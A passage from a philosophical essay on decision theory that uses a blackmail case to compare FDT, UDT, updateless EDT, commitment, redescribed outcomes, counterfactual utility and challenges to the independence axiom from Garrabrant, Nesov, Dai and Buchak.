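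Another of their cases, Retro Blackmail, shows why UDT also needs the second idea. The researcher now has a copy of the trading program's original code. The program has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus, and he works out from the old code what the program would do with that chance. A program that follows CDT reasons that nothing it does now can affect what the old code implies, so it declines to rewrite itself to refuse blackmail, and pays when the threat comes. If it were certain that the copy in the researcher's model would also decline, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

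The same thing can happen to the victim. Suppose the blackmailer made his forecast yesterday, and today she compares her policies without knowing whether he will threaten her. If she follows CDT, she holds the probability of a threat fixed at some number t. Paying is then worth −10t and refusing −100t, so she chooses to pay. Comparing policies therefore favours refusal only if she also lets the forecast vary with her policy, even though her policy no longer causes it.

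### Does Joyce's theorem cover functional decision theory?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a representation theorem supports treating FDT as an expected utility theory. Such a theorem is like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but it places conditions on the agent's beliefs as well as her preferences. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, proved one general enough to cover both CDT and EDT.

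Joyce's agent ranks propositions by how likely and how desirable they are under various suppositions. If her rankings satisfy his axioms, a probability function and a value function represent them. Write P(X ‖ C) for the probability of X on the supposition that C. This function has to satisfy three conditions:

- Coherence: for each C, the probabilities on the supposition that C obey the ordinary laws of probability.
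- Certainty: P(C ‖ C) = 1.
- Regularity: P(X ‖ C) is at least as high as P(X & C), the probability she actually gives to X and C together.

The theorem doesn't specify what kind of supposition the agent uses. EDT and CDT each add requirements, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT just adds different ones. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* describes a family of "suppositional" decision theories and requires their suppositions to meet only the first two conditions. Schwarz doubts that FDT meets even those.

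He begins with the supposition that FDT tells the victim to pay. If FDT is a fixed mathematical function that outputs "refuse" for our victim, then the proposition that it outputs "pay" is false in the same way as a wrong answer to a sum. Mathematicians do suppose such things in proofs by contradiction, but there they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT told the victim to pay, the blackmailer both would and would not threaten her, so no expected utility could be calculated.

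Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is only partly helpful, because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent may already know what she is going to do.

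Soares and Fallenstein ran into the same problem when they tried to write UDT as an algorithm. Their version goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches for a proof that the agent's choosing some particular policy implies that outcome, and returns the first policy for which it finds one. In Retro Blackmail the outcomes are 0, −100 and −150. The algorithm finds no proof that paying leads to 0, but finds one that refusing does, so it returns "refuse".

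But suppose the algorithm evaluates an agent that always chooses "low", where "high", "medium" and "low" would yield 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that this agent does not choose "medium", and therefore also that if it chooses "medium", the outcome is 3. The algorithm may therefore return "medium" as the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein report that this problem does not arise when the algorithm evaluates itself, because a proof that it would not choose some policy would lead it to choose that policy. Still, this version works only where policies provably lead to outcomes, so it cannot handle a blackmailer who errs one time in a hundred.

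Schwarz next objects that supposing FDT has a different output leads to incoherent probabilities. An agent who supposes this presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that FDT does not have that output. She is then certain of arithmetic and also of something it rules out, which the laws of probability forbid.

The objection closest to our case concerns certainty. If Joyce's C is the act of refusing a threat, its probability must be 1 on the supposition that the victim performs it. But on the supposition that FDT recommends refusing, the victim probably receives no threat, so the probability that she refuses one is only 0.01.

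A defender can meet this objection by choosing a different C. Joyce requires the set of suppositions to contain all the agent's acts but allows it to contain other propositions too. If C is "my procedure outputs refusal when threatened", then supposing C makes C certain, whether or not a threat ever comes. But the victim is then ranking her procedure's outputs. The theorem would show that she values policies by their expected utility, and a critic of her act could accept that.

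Kocurek has since answered the objections about impossibility and coherence in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He writes as a causal decision theorist who thinks the problem can be solved. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to one particular function, and that function could not have had a different output. It can also mean whichever algorithm I use, just as "the number of planets" can mean however many planets there are. Since I could have used a different algorithm, to suppose in this second sense that my algorithm outputs "pay" is to suppose something that could have been true. Schwarz had himself asked why Yudkowsky and Soares did not have the agent suppose that she is the kind of person who makes a certain choice.

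Kocurek thinks that this reading suits most people, who do not know what algorithm they follow, and that it arguably still gives the verdicts that supporters of FDT want. The reading doesn't help an agent who is certain which function she runs and would remain certain under any supposition. An artificial agent with access to its source code might be one. For such agents, Kocurek argues that even an impossible supposition can leave the probabilities coherent, if we separate the logical words in the agent's reasoning from those we use to state the laws of probability. An agent who supposes a contradiction can be certain of a sentence that she would write as "A and not A", while we, using "not" in the classical sense, assign probability 0 to every contradiction. He does not claim a complete theory of impossible suppositions, and he leaves open which available account is best.

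The looser reading also helps with an odd case of Schwarz's. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If not having children were the right choice under FDT, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children. This argument depends on supposing a change in FDT itself, and so in everyone who has ever used it. If he supposes only that his own algorithm has a different output, he has much less reason to think that his father would have chosen differently. The case for refusing blackmail needs only this narrower supposition, since the blackmailer is predicting only what the victim will do.

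Joyce's regularity condition raises a further difficulty, which bears directly on the dispute about updating. Let X be "there is a threat" and C be "my procedure outputs refusal when threatened". FDT gives X a probability of 0.01 on the supposition that C. Regularity then requires that the victim's actual probability for X and C together be at most 0.01. She meets this condition before the threat, because a refuser has only a 1 per cent chance of receiving one. After the threat she is certain of X, so her probability for X and C together is her probability that she would refuse, and she violates the condition unless that is 1 per cent or less. Joyce's theorem can therefore describe an FDT agent who has received a threat only in terms of probabilities that have not been updated on it. Those probabilities fit the FDT formula, but a critic will say that they are no longer her beliefs.

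Nobody seems to have published a representation theorem for FDT itself. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) has the nearest recent result. It keeps the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but applies them to a richer set of outcomes, so that an agent's utilities can coherently depend on what would have happened if she had acted otherwise, as in regret. An FDT agent's utilities need not depend on what would have happened otherwise.

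A defender of refusal can also avoid impossible suppositions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) classifies decision theories by whether the agent updates before choosing and whether she evaluates her options in the evidential, causal or functional way. In one of the six resulting theories, updateless EDT, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, using ordinary conditional probabilities and ignoring what she has since observed. For our victim, the probability of a threat is 0.99 given that she would pay and 0.01 given that she would refuse. The expected utilities are again −9.9 for paying and −1 for refusing, so she refuses. According to the paper, updateless EDT has none of FDT's problems about what an agent can know, and seems to differ from FDT only in cases that philosophers doubt are well defined.

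Updateless EDT has its own difficulty when an agent is already certain of her policy. If the victim assigns zero probability to being a payer, the probability of a threat given that she would pay is undefined under the usual definition of conditional probability. Joyce's framework allows more general functions that do give it a value, and he recommends them to evidential decision theorists for this reason.

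## The view that goals or prior commitments should do the work

FDT and updateless EDT both change the victim's decision rule. Schwarz thinks CDT can stay as it is, because an agent who follows it will refuse blackmail if she has suitable goals. She will also refuse if she bound herself beforehand, and some philosophers hold that merely having resolved to refuse can be enough.

### Pride and vengeance

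Situations like blackmail probably came up often in human evolution, so one might expect evolution to have favoured people who refuse. Schwarz replies that it could have done so by changing what people want instead of how they choose. If Donald is so proud that he would rather see himself and Stormy both ruined than submit, CDT tells him to refuse. Like FDT agents, CDT agents with a vengeful streak seldom face blackmail. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would choose CDT and make the agent care about what happens to others.

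In our case, suppose that paying also injures the victim's pride, which lowers her utility by a further k. Paying then has a utility of −10 − k and refusing still has −100, so she refuses if k is above 90. A blackmailer who can foresee this threatens her only 1 per cent of the time. Her expected utility before his forecast is −1, the same as an FDT agent's.

Vengeance works similarly. In the earlier game, the blackmailer gained 10 if the victim paid and lost 20 if she refused. Suppose she subtracts w times his payoff from her own. Paying is then worth −10 − 10w to her and refusing is worth −100 + 20w, so she refuses if w is above 3, which means she has to care more than three times as much about his losses as about her own.

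A fixed amount of pride protects her only against some threats. If k is 91 and she would lose 500 from exposure, she pays, although refusing is still the better policy against a blackmailer who is right 99 per cent of the time (an expected value of −5, compared with −9.9 for paying). In Schwarz's one-dollar case, if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she would have to value her pride at more than $999,999.

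Pride also makes her refuse when refusing does no good. An unresponsive blackmailer would have threatened her whatever her character, and an FDT agent would pay him. The proud victim refuses and loses 100, where a victim without pride loses 10. She has chosen correctly by her own utilities, since paying would have given her −101, but her pride leaves her 90 worse off here by the original measure. She could avoid this if she resented only blackmailers who had targeted her because she seemed likely to pay. Her resentment would then have to depend on the same facts about the blackmailer as the policy calculation does.

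Critics of refusal can accept all of this. Our original table already allows for pride, so the proud victim is in a different case. For the original victim, the proposal amounts to advising him to become a different person before the blackmailer makes his forecast.

Some would also question the goals themselves. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, considers the view that a rational agent cannot have senseless and destructive revenge as an end, because rationality may require more than serving whatever ends one has. On that view, a vengeful victim is still irrational, but the fault is in what she wants. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms impose no such limit on ends, so this criticism has to come from outside expected utility theory.

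### What a commitment is worth

Commitment does not change the victim's goals. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. He considers it uncontroversial that someone who can bind herself before the prediction to take one box should do so.

The same holds for blackmail. As we saw, a CDT agent would pay up to 8.9 to bind herself before the blackmailer makes his forecast. After the forecast, being bound can only turn a loss of 10 into a loss of 100, so she would pay to avoid it.

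The blackmailer also has to find out about her commitment. Suppose he notices it with probability d and otherwise treats her as someone who would pay. The chance of a threat is then 0.01d + 0.99(1 − d), or 0.99 − 0.98d, and she loses 100 each time he makes one. She does better than an uncommitted payer if d is above about 0.91, and worse if it is below that.

She could keep her freedom to choose and deposit something valuable with a lawyer, which she would forfeit if she ever paid a blackmailer. If the deposit were worth more than 90 to her, refusing would be her best act, as it is for the proud victim. Few people have made such arrangements, though, and the harder case is a victim who has only resolved to refuse.

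### Whether an intention gives a reason to carry it out

Philosophers discussed this at length during the Cold War, because nuclear deterrence seemed to depend on it. Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. It cannot bluff, because its rival would probably learn the truth through leaks or espionage. But the nation also knows that if the attack came anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill millions of innocent people.

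Kavka thinks it can be right to form a deterrent intention even though carrying it out would be wrong. He treats this as an exception to the common assumption among moralists that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. An intention normally matters because it leads to the act, but a deterrent intention itself affects what the rival does, and if it succeeds, the occasion for the act never arises.

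But Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good agent could not form the intention to retaliate. She can pledge to retaliate, but a disposition counts as a rational intention only if it is based in the right way on her view of the reasons for the act. Here all her reasons favour having the intention, and none favours retaliating. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains*, describes two ways to escape the paradox. One can agree with Anthony Kenny that forming the intention is wrong, or with David Gauthier that fulfilling it is right.

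A blackmail victim who resolves to refuse is in a similar position, except that her reasons for backing down are prudential. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) also removes the moral element. A billionaire offers a person $1,000,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire is very good at detecting intentions and pays on the intention alone, so in the morning she has nothing to gain by drinking. Kavka concludes that drinking would be irrational and that a person who knows this cannot form the intention.

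In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) thinks that she should drink the toxin. If she could get the money only by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin, that would be worth doing. Deciding to drink is easier, and a theory that rules it out leaves a rational agent looking for ways around her own rationality.

Gauthier's opponent can reply that drinking the toxin is like holding a false belief because it is useful. An agent may benefit from becoming someone who would drink it, but that doesn't make drinking it rational. Gauthier rejects the comparison. Beliefs are held to the standard of truth, whatever good or harm they do, but he denies that acts have any comparable standard apart from the agent's aim that her life go well. He concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating by their whole effect on her life, including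 the options they make available, and call an act rational if it comes from the best way of deliberating. Schwarz would reject this because he thinks that what the victim should do depends only on what she can still bring about.

Gauthier's view is close to resolute choice, on which an agent follows the best overall plan even when reconsidering would favour something else. In 1984 his view supported refusing blackmail, because he held that if it was rational to form an intention, it was rational to carry it out, as long as circumstances were as the agent had foreseen. By 1994 he had withdrawn this defence of deterrence and required that, when the time comes, carrying out the intention should leave the agent better off than if she had never committed herself.

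| | If she had never committed herself | If she committed herself and carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin | No money and no illness | $1,000,000 and a day's illness |
| Parfit's driver in the desert | Probable death | Survival, at a cost of $1,000 |
| Blackmail, after a threat | A loss of about 10 | A loss of 100 |

The agent therefore drinks the toxin and pays the driver, but the victim pays the blackmailer. Gauthier explains the difference by contrasting assurances with threats. When an assurance works, the other person does his part and the agent then has to do hers. A threat has already failed if she has to carry it out. The resolve to refuse blackmail has likewise failed if the victim has to act on it. FDT recommends keeping to the plan in all three cases, so Gauthier's later theory cannot substitute for it.

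Gauthier argues that an agent whose threat fails learns something new, because she believed that threatening was her best course and now knows that it wasn't. This seems too quick. The victim knew that a refuser had a 1 per cent chance of receiving a threat, so receiving one shows only that her plan has turned out badly, not that she had misjudged the odds. Schwarz and the defenders of FDT disagree about whether this should change her mind.

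His stricter test can also leave people with less on average. In one of his examples, a farmer would gain from promising to return a neighbour's help. Mutual help has a 0.8 chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 0.2 chance of being worth nothing, while working alone is worth 5. Keeping the promise in every case would be worth 6.4 on average. But if mutual help turned out to be worth nothing, he would be worse off than if he had never promised, so under the stricter test he would not keep the promise. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so the farmer works alone and gets 5.

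Gauthier can justify carrying out some threats by letting the agent adopt a general policy and asking whether she is better off than if she had adopted none. Suppose one of a hundred potential blackmailers has threatened our victim. She loses 100 by refusing him, but as a payer she would have expected to lose 990 over the hundred encounters, so she may refuse. If she has been threatened only once, refusing passes the test from the eleventh encounter on, because a payer would have lost 108.9 on average by then. Gauthier counts benefits that the policy has already brought, so the victim may refuse even if she will never meet another blackmailer.

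If this is the only potential blackmailer she ever meets, she should pay. She should also pay when facing what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, where one failure would lose her more than the whole policy could gain. A threat of ruin over a dollar would be apocalyptic unless she had more than a million encounters whose gains could offset the loss. He does remark that a policy of resisting threats may be the rational response to people who make them, but leaves the question open.

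### Redescribing the outcomes

Another defence of refusal leaves the victim unchanged but describes her outcomes in more detail. Our table has one entry for exposure. If we split it into "exposed" and "exposed after standing firm", and give the second a utility of −9, refusing becomes better than paying.

Decision theorists have treated many apparent counterexamples in this way. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz mentions Amartya Sen's polite agent, who prefers the second-largest slice of cake, and Mark Machina's mother, who cares about fairness when she gives her children a treat. Both seem to violate expected utility theory if utility depends only on cake and treats. Paul Weirich and James Dreier, among others, have pointed out that the violations disappear once politeness or fairness is part of the outcome.

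If nothing restricts how we assign utilities, any behaviour can be made to fit expected utility theory. Someone who paid blackmailers on Mondays and defied them on Tuesdays, for no reason, would maximise utility if we assigned 1 to whatever she chose each day and 0 to whatever she rejected.

Under Broome's limit, as under the rule in *Money-Pump Arguments*, two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This excludes the difference between Monday and Tuesday, but probably not the difference between plain exposure and exposure after standing firm, since people can reasonably care about their integrity. The limit doesn't determine how much they may care. On von Neumann's method, a utility of −9 means that the victim would rather have certain exposure after standing firm than a 10 per cent risk of plain exposure. If she does have that preference, she is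 the proud victim again. Otherwise, the utility fits her behaviour but doesn't correctly represent what she values.

Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin think principles for telling outcomes apart are not enough. They ask whether a redescription still works when developed into a proper theory, and are mostly sceptical about the results.

One candidate for such a theory starts from the idea that the value of what happens can depend on what could have happened. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, give the example of a hospital with one kidney and two patients who need it equally. Most people find the death of one patient less bad if the hospital held a fair lottery, because that patient had a chance. Broome had asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does, and the economist Paul Samuelson had argued along similar lines for independence.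 Bradley and Stefánsson reply that it is reasonable to care about what could have happened. They also show that "only what actually happens matters" and independence are separate requirements, so an argument for one is not by itself an argument for the other.

### Utilities that depend on what would have happened

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Benedikt Koch, Kosuke Imai and Tomasz Strzalecki work out when such concerns satisfy the axioms. Their opening example is a doctor who must choose between a standard treatment and an experimental drug. An ordinary utility function depends on which treatment she gives and whether the patient survives, while a counterfactual one can also depend on whether the patient would have survived the other treatment. It can therefore assign lower utility to killing a patient who would have lived than to failing to save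 one who could have lived.

Koch and colleagues apply the axioms to lotteries over full descriptions that state what the agent chose and what would have resulted from every available choice. They prove that the agent's preferences among these lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if some counterfactual utility function represents them. As in the original theorem, the function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

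The axioms can fail if we record only what actually happened. Suppose that three options each yield one of three equally likely results:

- A yields 2, 4 or 9.
- B yields 1, 6 or 8.
- C yields 3, 5 or 7.

Suppose an agent chooses between two of three gambles, A, B and C, whose results are independent, and cares only about getting more than the other option would have given her. A beats B with probability 5/9, B beats C with probability 5/9, and C beats A with probability 5/9. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which violates transitivity. There is no cycle if the options are fully described, because getting A when the alternative was B is a different prospect from getting A when the alternative was C. The independence axiom can also hold over full descriptions and fail over actual results.

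An additional axiom restores ordinary utilities. Under it, the agent is indifferent between two lotteries if they involve the same choice in the same circumstances and give the same probabilities to that choice's actual results, whatever the other choices would have led to. Her utility may still depend on what she chose as well as what resulted. The proud victim's preferences can therefore be represented without counterfactual utilities, since her extra disutility comes from the act of paying.

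Counterfactual utilities probably do not help the original victim. Once the blackmailer has threatened her, paying would have kept the secret safe, so exposure is worse than −100 if she is prone to regret. Her utilities would favour refusing only if they added more than 90 for having stood firm when she could have paid. The theorem allows this, but it also allows any other assignment of numbers to full descriptions.

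Koch and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss an objection by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, who describe a counterfactual utility function on which a player of Russian roulette should prefer a 1/6 chance of death to a 1/7 chance. The function gives half as much credit for a life saved by the safer option as for one saved by the riskier option. That seems absurd for roulette. But a judge whose utility function has the same numbers might release defendants instead of imposing bail, even if this led to slightly more rearrests, because she thinks it worse to cause harm by state coercion than to fail to prevent it. Whether a utility function is reasonable depends on what it is about, and the axioms do not settle that.

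### Which charges remain

A victim whose pride is worth more than 90 to her does not violate expected utility theory in any of the three senses we distinguished earlier. Refusing is her best act, her preferences can satisfy every axiom, and her behavior fits a utility function that accurately describes her. Binding herself to refuse also answers the objection to the act, because she then either cannot pay or would lose more by paying than by refusing. Binding doesn't change her preferences, so it neither creates nor removes a violation of the axioms. A mere resolution to refuse answers the objection only if we accept Gauthier's 1984 view, or if we accept his later view and the victim has enough other encounters.

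We can always rebut the charge that no utility function fits her behaviour by redescribing the outcomes. Redescription can also remove an apparent breach of an axiom, provided that the new outcomes differ in a way that a rational person could care about. But the objection to the act remains unless she actually values standing firm at more than 90. None of this helps a victim who has exactly the losses in our original table and did nothing to bind herself before the forecast. If she is right to refuse, the critics' standard for judging her act must be mistaken.

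## The view that rational agents need not satisfy the independence axiom

The critics' standard requires the victim to discard the possibilities that the threat has ruled out. If that standard is mistaken, the usual arguments for the axioms may also be in doubt, because they too concern agents who learn something and then choose. In 2022, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on decision theory, argued that these arguments assume the same kind of updating. If he is right, nobody has given an agent who rejects updating a reason to maximise expected utility, so defenders of refusal need not show that refusal maximises it over policies.

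### Updating and the case for independence

Suppose an agent will receive a prize C if a fair coin lands tails, and will choose between A and B if it lands heads. She prefers A to B on their own, but prefers an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or C, which violates independence. Before the toss, she therefore plans to take B if the coin lands heads. Defenders of the axiom expect her to switch to A once it does, because C is no longer possible, and object that her preferences stop her from carrying out her own plans.

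Garrabrant replies that the agent will switch only if she stops caring about what would have happened on tails. An updateless agent keeps caring about it, so she still sees herself as choosing between two lotteries that both include C, and she takes B as planned. As far as Garrabrant knows, every argument for utility assumes or implies that once an agent observes something, she stops caring about the possible worlds where she observed something else.

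Garrabrant also thinks that a capable agent who could inspect and rewrite her own way of deciding might well become updateless. Agents who update will often want to bind themselves in advance, which gives them a reason to change how they decide. People who expect capable agents to develop a utility function usually appeal to the same kind of self-correction. Garrabrant thinks self-correction may instead make them updateless, and possibly lead them away from having a utility function.

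Garrabrant calls utility theory a theoretical mistake, which is a stronger charge than saying that humans fail to live up to it. But he claims only that rational agents don't need to have a utility function. An updateless agent may happen to satisfy independence, and if she also satisfies the other axioms, she has a utility function. Garrabrant adds that nobody yet has a fully coherent decision theory. He is confident only that anyone who accepts the usual style of argument for independence should also accept arguments for updating.

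FDT and UDT, as stated, still require the agent to maximise expected utility. Garrabrant explains how an agent could choose a policy without doing so. An agent who can rank all lotteries from best to worst, with ties allowed, can consider the lottery each policy gives under her prior and adopt the policy whose lottery ranks highest, whether or not her ranking satisfies independence.

This removes a reason to accept the axiom but doesn't give a reason to violate it. An updateless agent who cares only about her average loss can still maximise expected utility.

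### An agent with only one decision

Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the online discussions that led to UDT, has a more radical argument. The axioms require an agent's decisions to cohere with one another, so they apply only if she makes several decisions. An agent who chooses a policy at the outset makes just one. Our victim prefers a 0.01 chance of losing 100 to a 0.99 chance of losing 10, with no loss otherwise in either case. Independence would also constrain how she ranks the same two lotteries when each is mixed with an even chance of a holiday, but she never has to choose between those mixtures. Nesov says that asking what she would choose means imagining that someone suddenly prohibits most of her policies and that she then updates on which ones remain, which doesn't happen to her.

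If Nesov's reasoning is sound, an agent who makes a single choice has no reason to satisfy transitivity either. Like independence, transitivity relates several preferences, and such an agent needs only a best option, not a ranking of the rest.

Nesov considers expected utility no more of a mistake than updatelessness, because he thinks both have a serious flaw. In his view, expected utility theory makes agents update when they shouldn't, while updatelessness lacks a concept of coherence. He thinks coherence of some kind is a natural principle that any decision theory needs, though he cannot say exactly what kind.

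### Dai's two vaccines

These doubts go back to Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), which predates his proposal of UDT by about two months. Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when one is in the world, rather than about what the world is like. In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works, so you press C.

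Let p be the probability that you are the original, and let A and B stand for "I receive vaccine A" and "I receive vaccine B". Independence implies that the first of these comparisons holds if and only if the second does:

- pA + (1 − p)A is better than pB + (1 − p)A
- pA + (1 − p)B is better than pB + (1 − p)B

The first is false, because giving both people vaccine A is worse than giving them different vaccines. The second is true for the same reason. What you want for yourself depends on what happens to the other person.

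Dai saw that the violation disappears if we describe what happens to both people, as in "we both receive vaccine A". But then the probability of being the original doesn't affect the decision. I think this shows that the example doesn't violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom. In their lotteries only one of the possible outcomes happens, whereas here both people receive a vaccine.

Nesov replied to Dai that the point extends to every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade with one another. He called independence an "approximation, adequate for our low-intelligence times". Suppose a coin toss determines which of two agents comes to exist, and each could produce either 1 unit of what it values or 3 units of what the other values. Each agent's expected gain is 0.5 if both would serve themselves and 1.5 if each would serve the other. So the right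 choice for one agent after the toss depends on what the other would have done.

A commenter objected that nobody can benefit an agent who doesn't exist. Nesov answered that people care about worlds they are absent from, such as the world after their own death. His proposal also requires each agent to be able to work out what the other would have done. Like counterfactual mugging, the proposal is more convincing before the coin toss than after it.

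Nesov proposed comparing whole strategies instead of single acts, which became a central idea of UDT. Dai's first statement of UDT still used expected utility to handle uncertainty about mathematics, but he called this a placeholder. He has since said that, as far as he knows, the problem is still open.

### Fairness as a reason to violate the axiom

An agent might also have reasons to violate independence that involve no predictors or copies. In Machina's example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, a girl and a boy. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. No utility function over "the girl gets it" and "the boy gets it" fits these preferences, because the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, which cannot be higher than both.

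Her preferences violate independence. She prefers the coin toss to giving the girl the treat. If we mix each option with an even chance that the boy gets the treat, then by independence she must prefer a lottery that gives the boy a 3/4 chance to one that gives him a 1/2 chance, which is the coin toss. She also prefers the coin toss to giving the boy the treat. If we mix each of these options with an even chance of the coin toss, then by independence she must prefer the coin toss to the lottery that gives the boy a 3/4 chance. So she would have to prefer each lottery to the other.

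Once the coin has landed in the girl's favour, the mother doesn't want to toss it again, because she still gives weight to the chance the boy had. She treats this lost possibility much as an updateless agent would.

Garrabrant's theory of geometric rationality permits such preferences. An agent may have several weighted utility functions, each with values between 0 and 1. She evaluates a lottery by the weighted geometric mean of its expected utilities under these functions. With two equally weighted functions, this is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities. If the mother has one such function for each child, with value 1 if that child gets the treat and 0 otherwise, then giving the treat to either child for certain scores √(1 × 0) = 0, while the coin toss scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. An agent with only one utility function maximises its expected value, so the theory permits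 everything that expected utility theory permits and more.

His main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and since Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, where he would be much happier than in either city. For Alice, California is about as good as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't. The following utilities, added here, fit the story.

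| | Alice | Bob | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.346 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.447 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.608 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.600 |

Adding the same 80 per cent chance of California reverses their preference between Atlanta and Boston, which violates independence. If they simply added their utilities, they would choose Boston in both cases. When the offer falls through, they still move to Atlanta, because they take into account the good prospects Bob had.

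Some readers object that a couple isn't an agent. One cites John Harsanyi's theorem from the 1950s that a rational group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. But Harsanyi assumed that the group's preferences satisfy the axioms, so his theorem can't show that they should. Garrabrant says he used a couple only to make the wish for fairness easier to see, and that one person can reasonably balance her own different kinds of preference in the same way.

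Another objection is that Alice and Bob would both do better with a kind of insurance, under which they move to Boston if the offer fails, and Bob compensates Alice. Garrabrant replies that he chose such a large decision because compensation might not be possible. That reply limits the example, since many couples could find something to trade. A third reader would remove the violation by redescribing the outcomes so that the couple's utilities depend on whether Bob got the offer.

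### The Allais choices and Buchak's rule

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices between gambles for large sums. In the usual version, a person first chooses between A and B, then between C and D.

- A: $1 million for certain.
- B: a 0.89 chance of $1 million, a 0.10 chance of $5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing.
- C: a 0.11 chance of $1 million and a 0.89 chance of nothing.
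- D: a 0.10 chance of $5 million and a 0.90 chance of nothing.

Many people choose A and D, which violates independence. Let Z be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A offers a 0.11 chance of $1 million, B offers a 0.11 chance of Z, and both give $1 million otherwise. C and D offer the same 0.11 chances, but both give nothing otherwise. Independence therefore requires someone who prefers $1 million to Z to choose A and C, and someone who prefers Z to choose B and D.

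Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), discusses three responses: rejecting expected utility theory, calling the preferences irrational, or redescribing the outcomes so that the preferences fit the theory. She defends the first. On a typical redescription, getting nothing after turning down a certain million involves regret, and so is worse than simply getting nothing. To exclude regret, we can suppose that all the money goes to a charity and that the chooser will never learn the result. Anyone who would still choose A and D needs a defence that doesn't rely on regret.

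Buchak defends this view by arguing that a rational agent may care about the overall spread of a gamble as well as its average utility. To value a gamble by her rule, we start with the utility of the worst possible outcome. We then go up through the outcomes in order, adding each increase in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function that describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent has r(p) below p, so possible gains count for less.

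Buchak illustrates the rule with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million:

A = 1

B = 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901

C = 0 + 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

D = 0 + 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

The agent chooses A and D. With the same utilities, an expected utility maximiser would choose B (1.09 against 1) and D (0.20 against 0.11). In both pairs, the riskier gamble is one percentage point less likely to pay at least $1 million. On Buchak's rule, the drop from 1 to 0.99 reduces the gamble's value by 0.0199, while the drop from 0.11 to 0.10 reduces it by only 0.0021. The chance of the larger prize adds 0.01 each time, which outweighs the second reduction but not the first.

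*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) explains the rule in terms of outcomes instead of increases. An outcome's weight depends on its own probability and on the probability of getting something strictly better. In B, getting nothing has a probability of 0.01, but this agent gives it a weight of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, almost twice the weight it has in expected utility theory.

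An updateless agent could use Buchak's rule to choose a policy. Take the blackmailer who forecasts correctly with probability q, and let the victim have the same risk function. Her two policies are then worth:

Paying = −10 + 10(1 − q)²

Refusing = −100 + 100q²

She refuses if q is above about 0.949, whereas an expected utility maximiser refuses above about 0.909. Against a blackmailer who is right 99 per cent of the time, refusing is worth −1.99 to her and paying is worth about −10. Someone this averse to risk will therefore still refuse a very accurate blackmailer, but will pay one who is right 93 per cent of the time.

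A risk function of p² is rather extreme. If utility is linear in dollars, a person with that function would turn down an even chance of winning $299 or losing $100. The rule also gives different answers depending on how finely we divide the outcomes. A gamble that gives utilities of 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability is worth 5/9, but if we first combine the 0 and the 1 into a single outcome, valued by the same rule, it is worth only 4/9.

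Buchak therefore applies her rule only to final outcomes, whose value to the agent depends on nothing further. But a million dollars is not a final outcome, because illness or bad luck might still spoil the winner's life. Critics of the rule modelled this by adding to each prize a normally distributed uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.2 on Buchak's utility scale. Gamble A was then worth about 0.887 and B about 0.900, so the agent no longer made the usual choice. The critics could restore that choice only by assuming less uncertainty about life than they found plausible and a risk function that was extreme or very specific.

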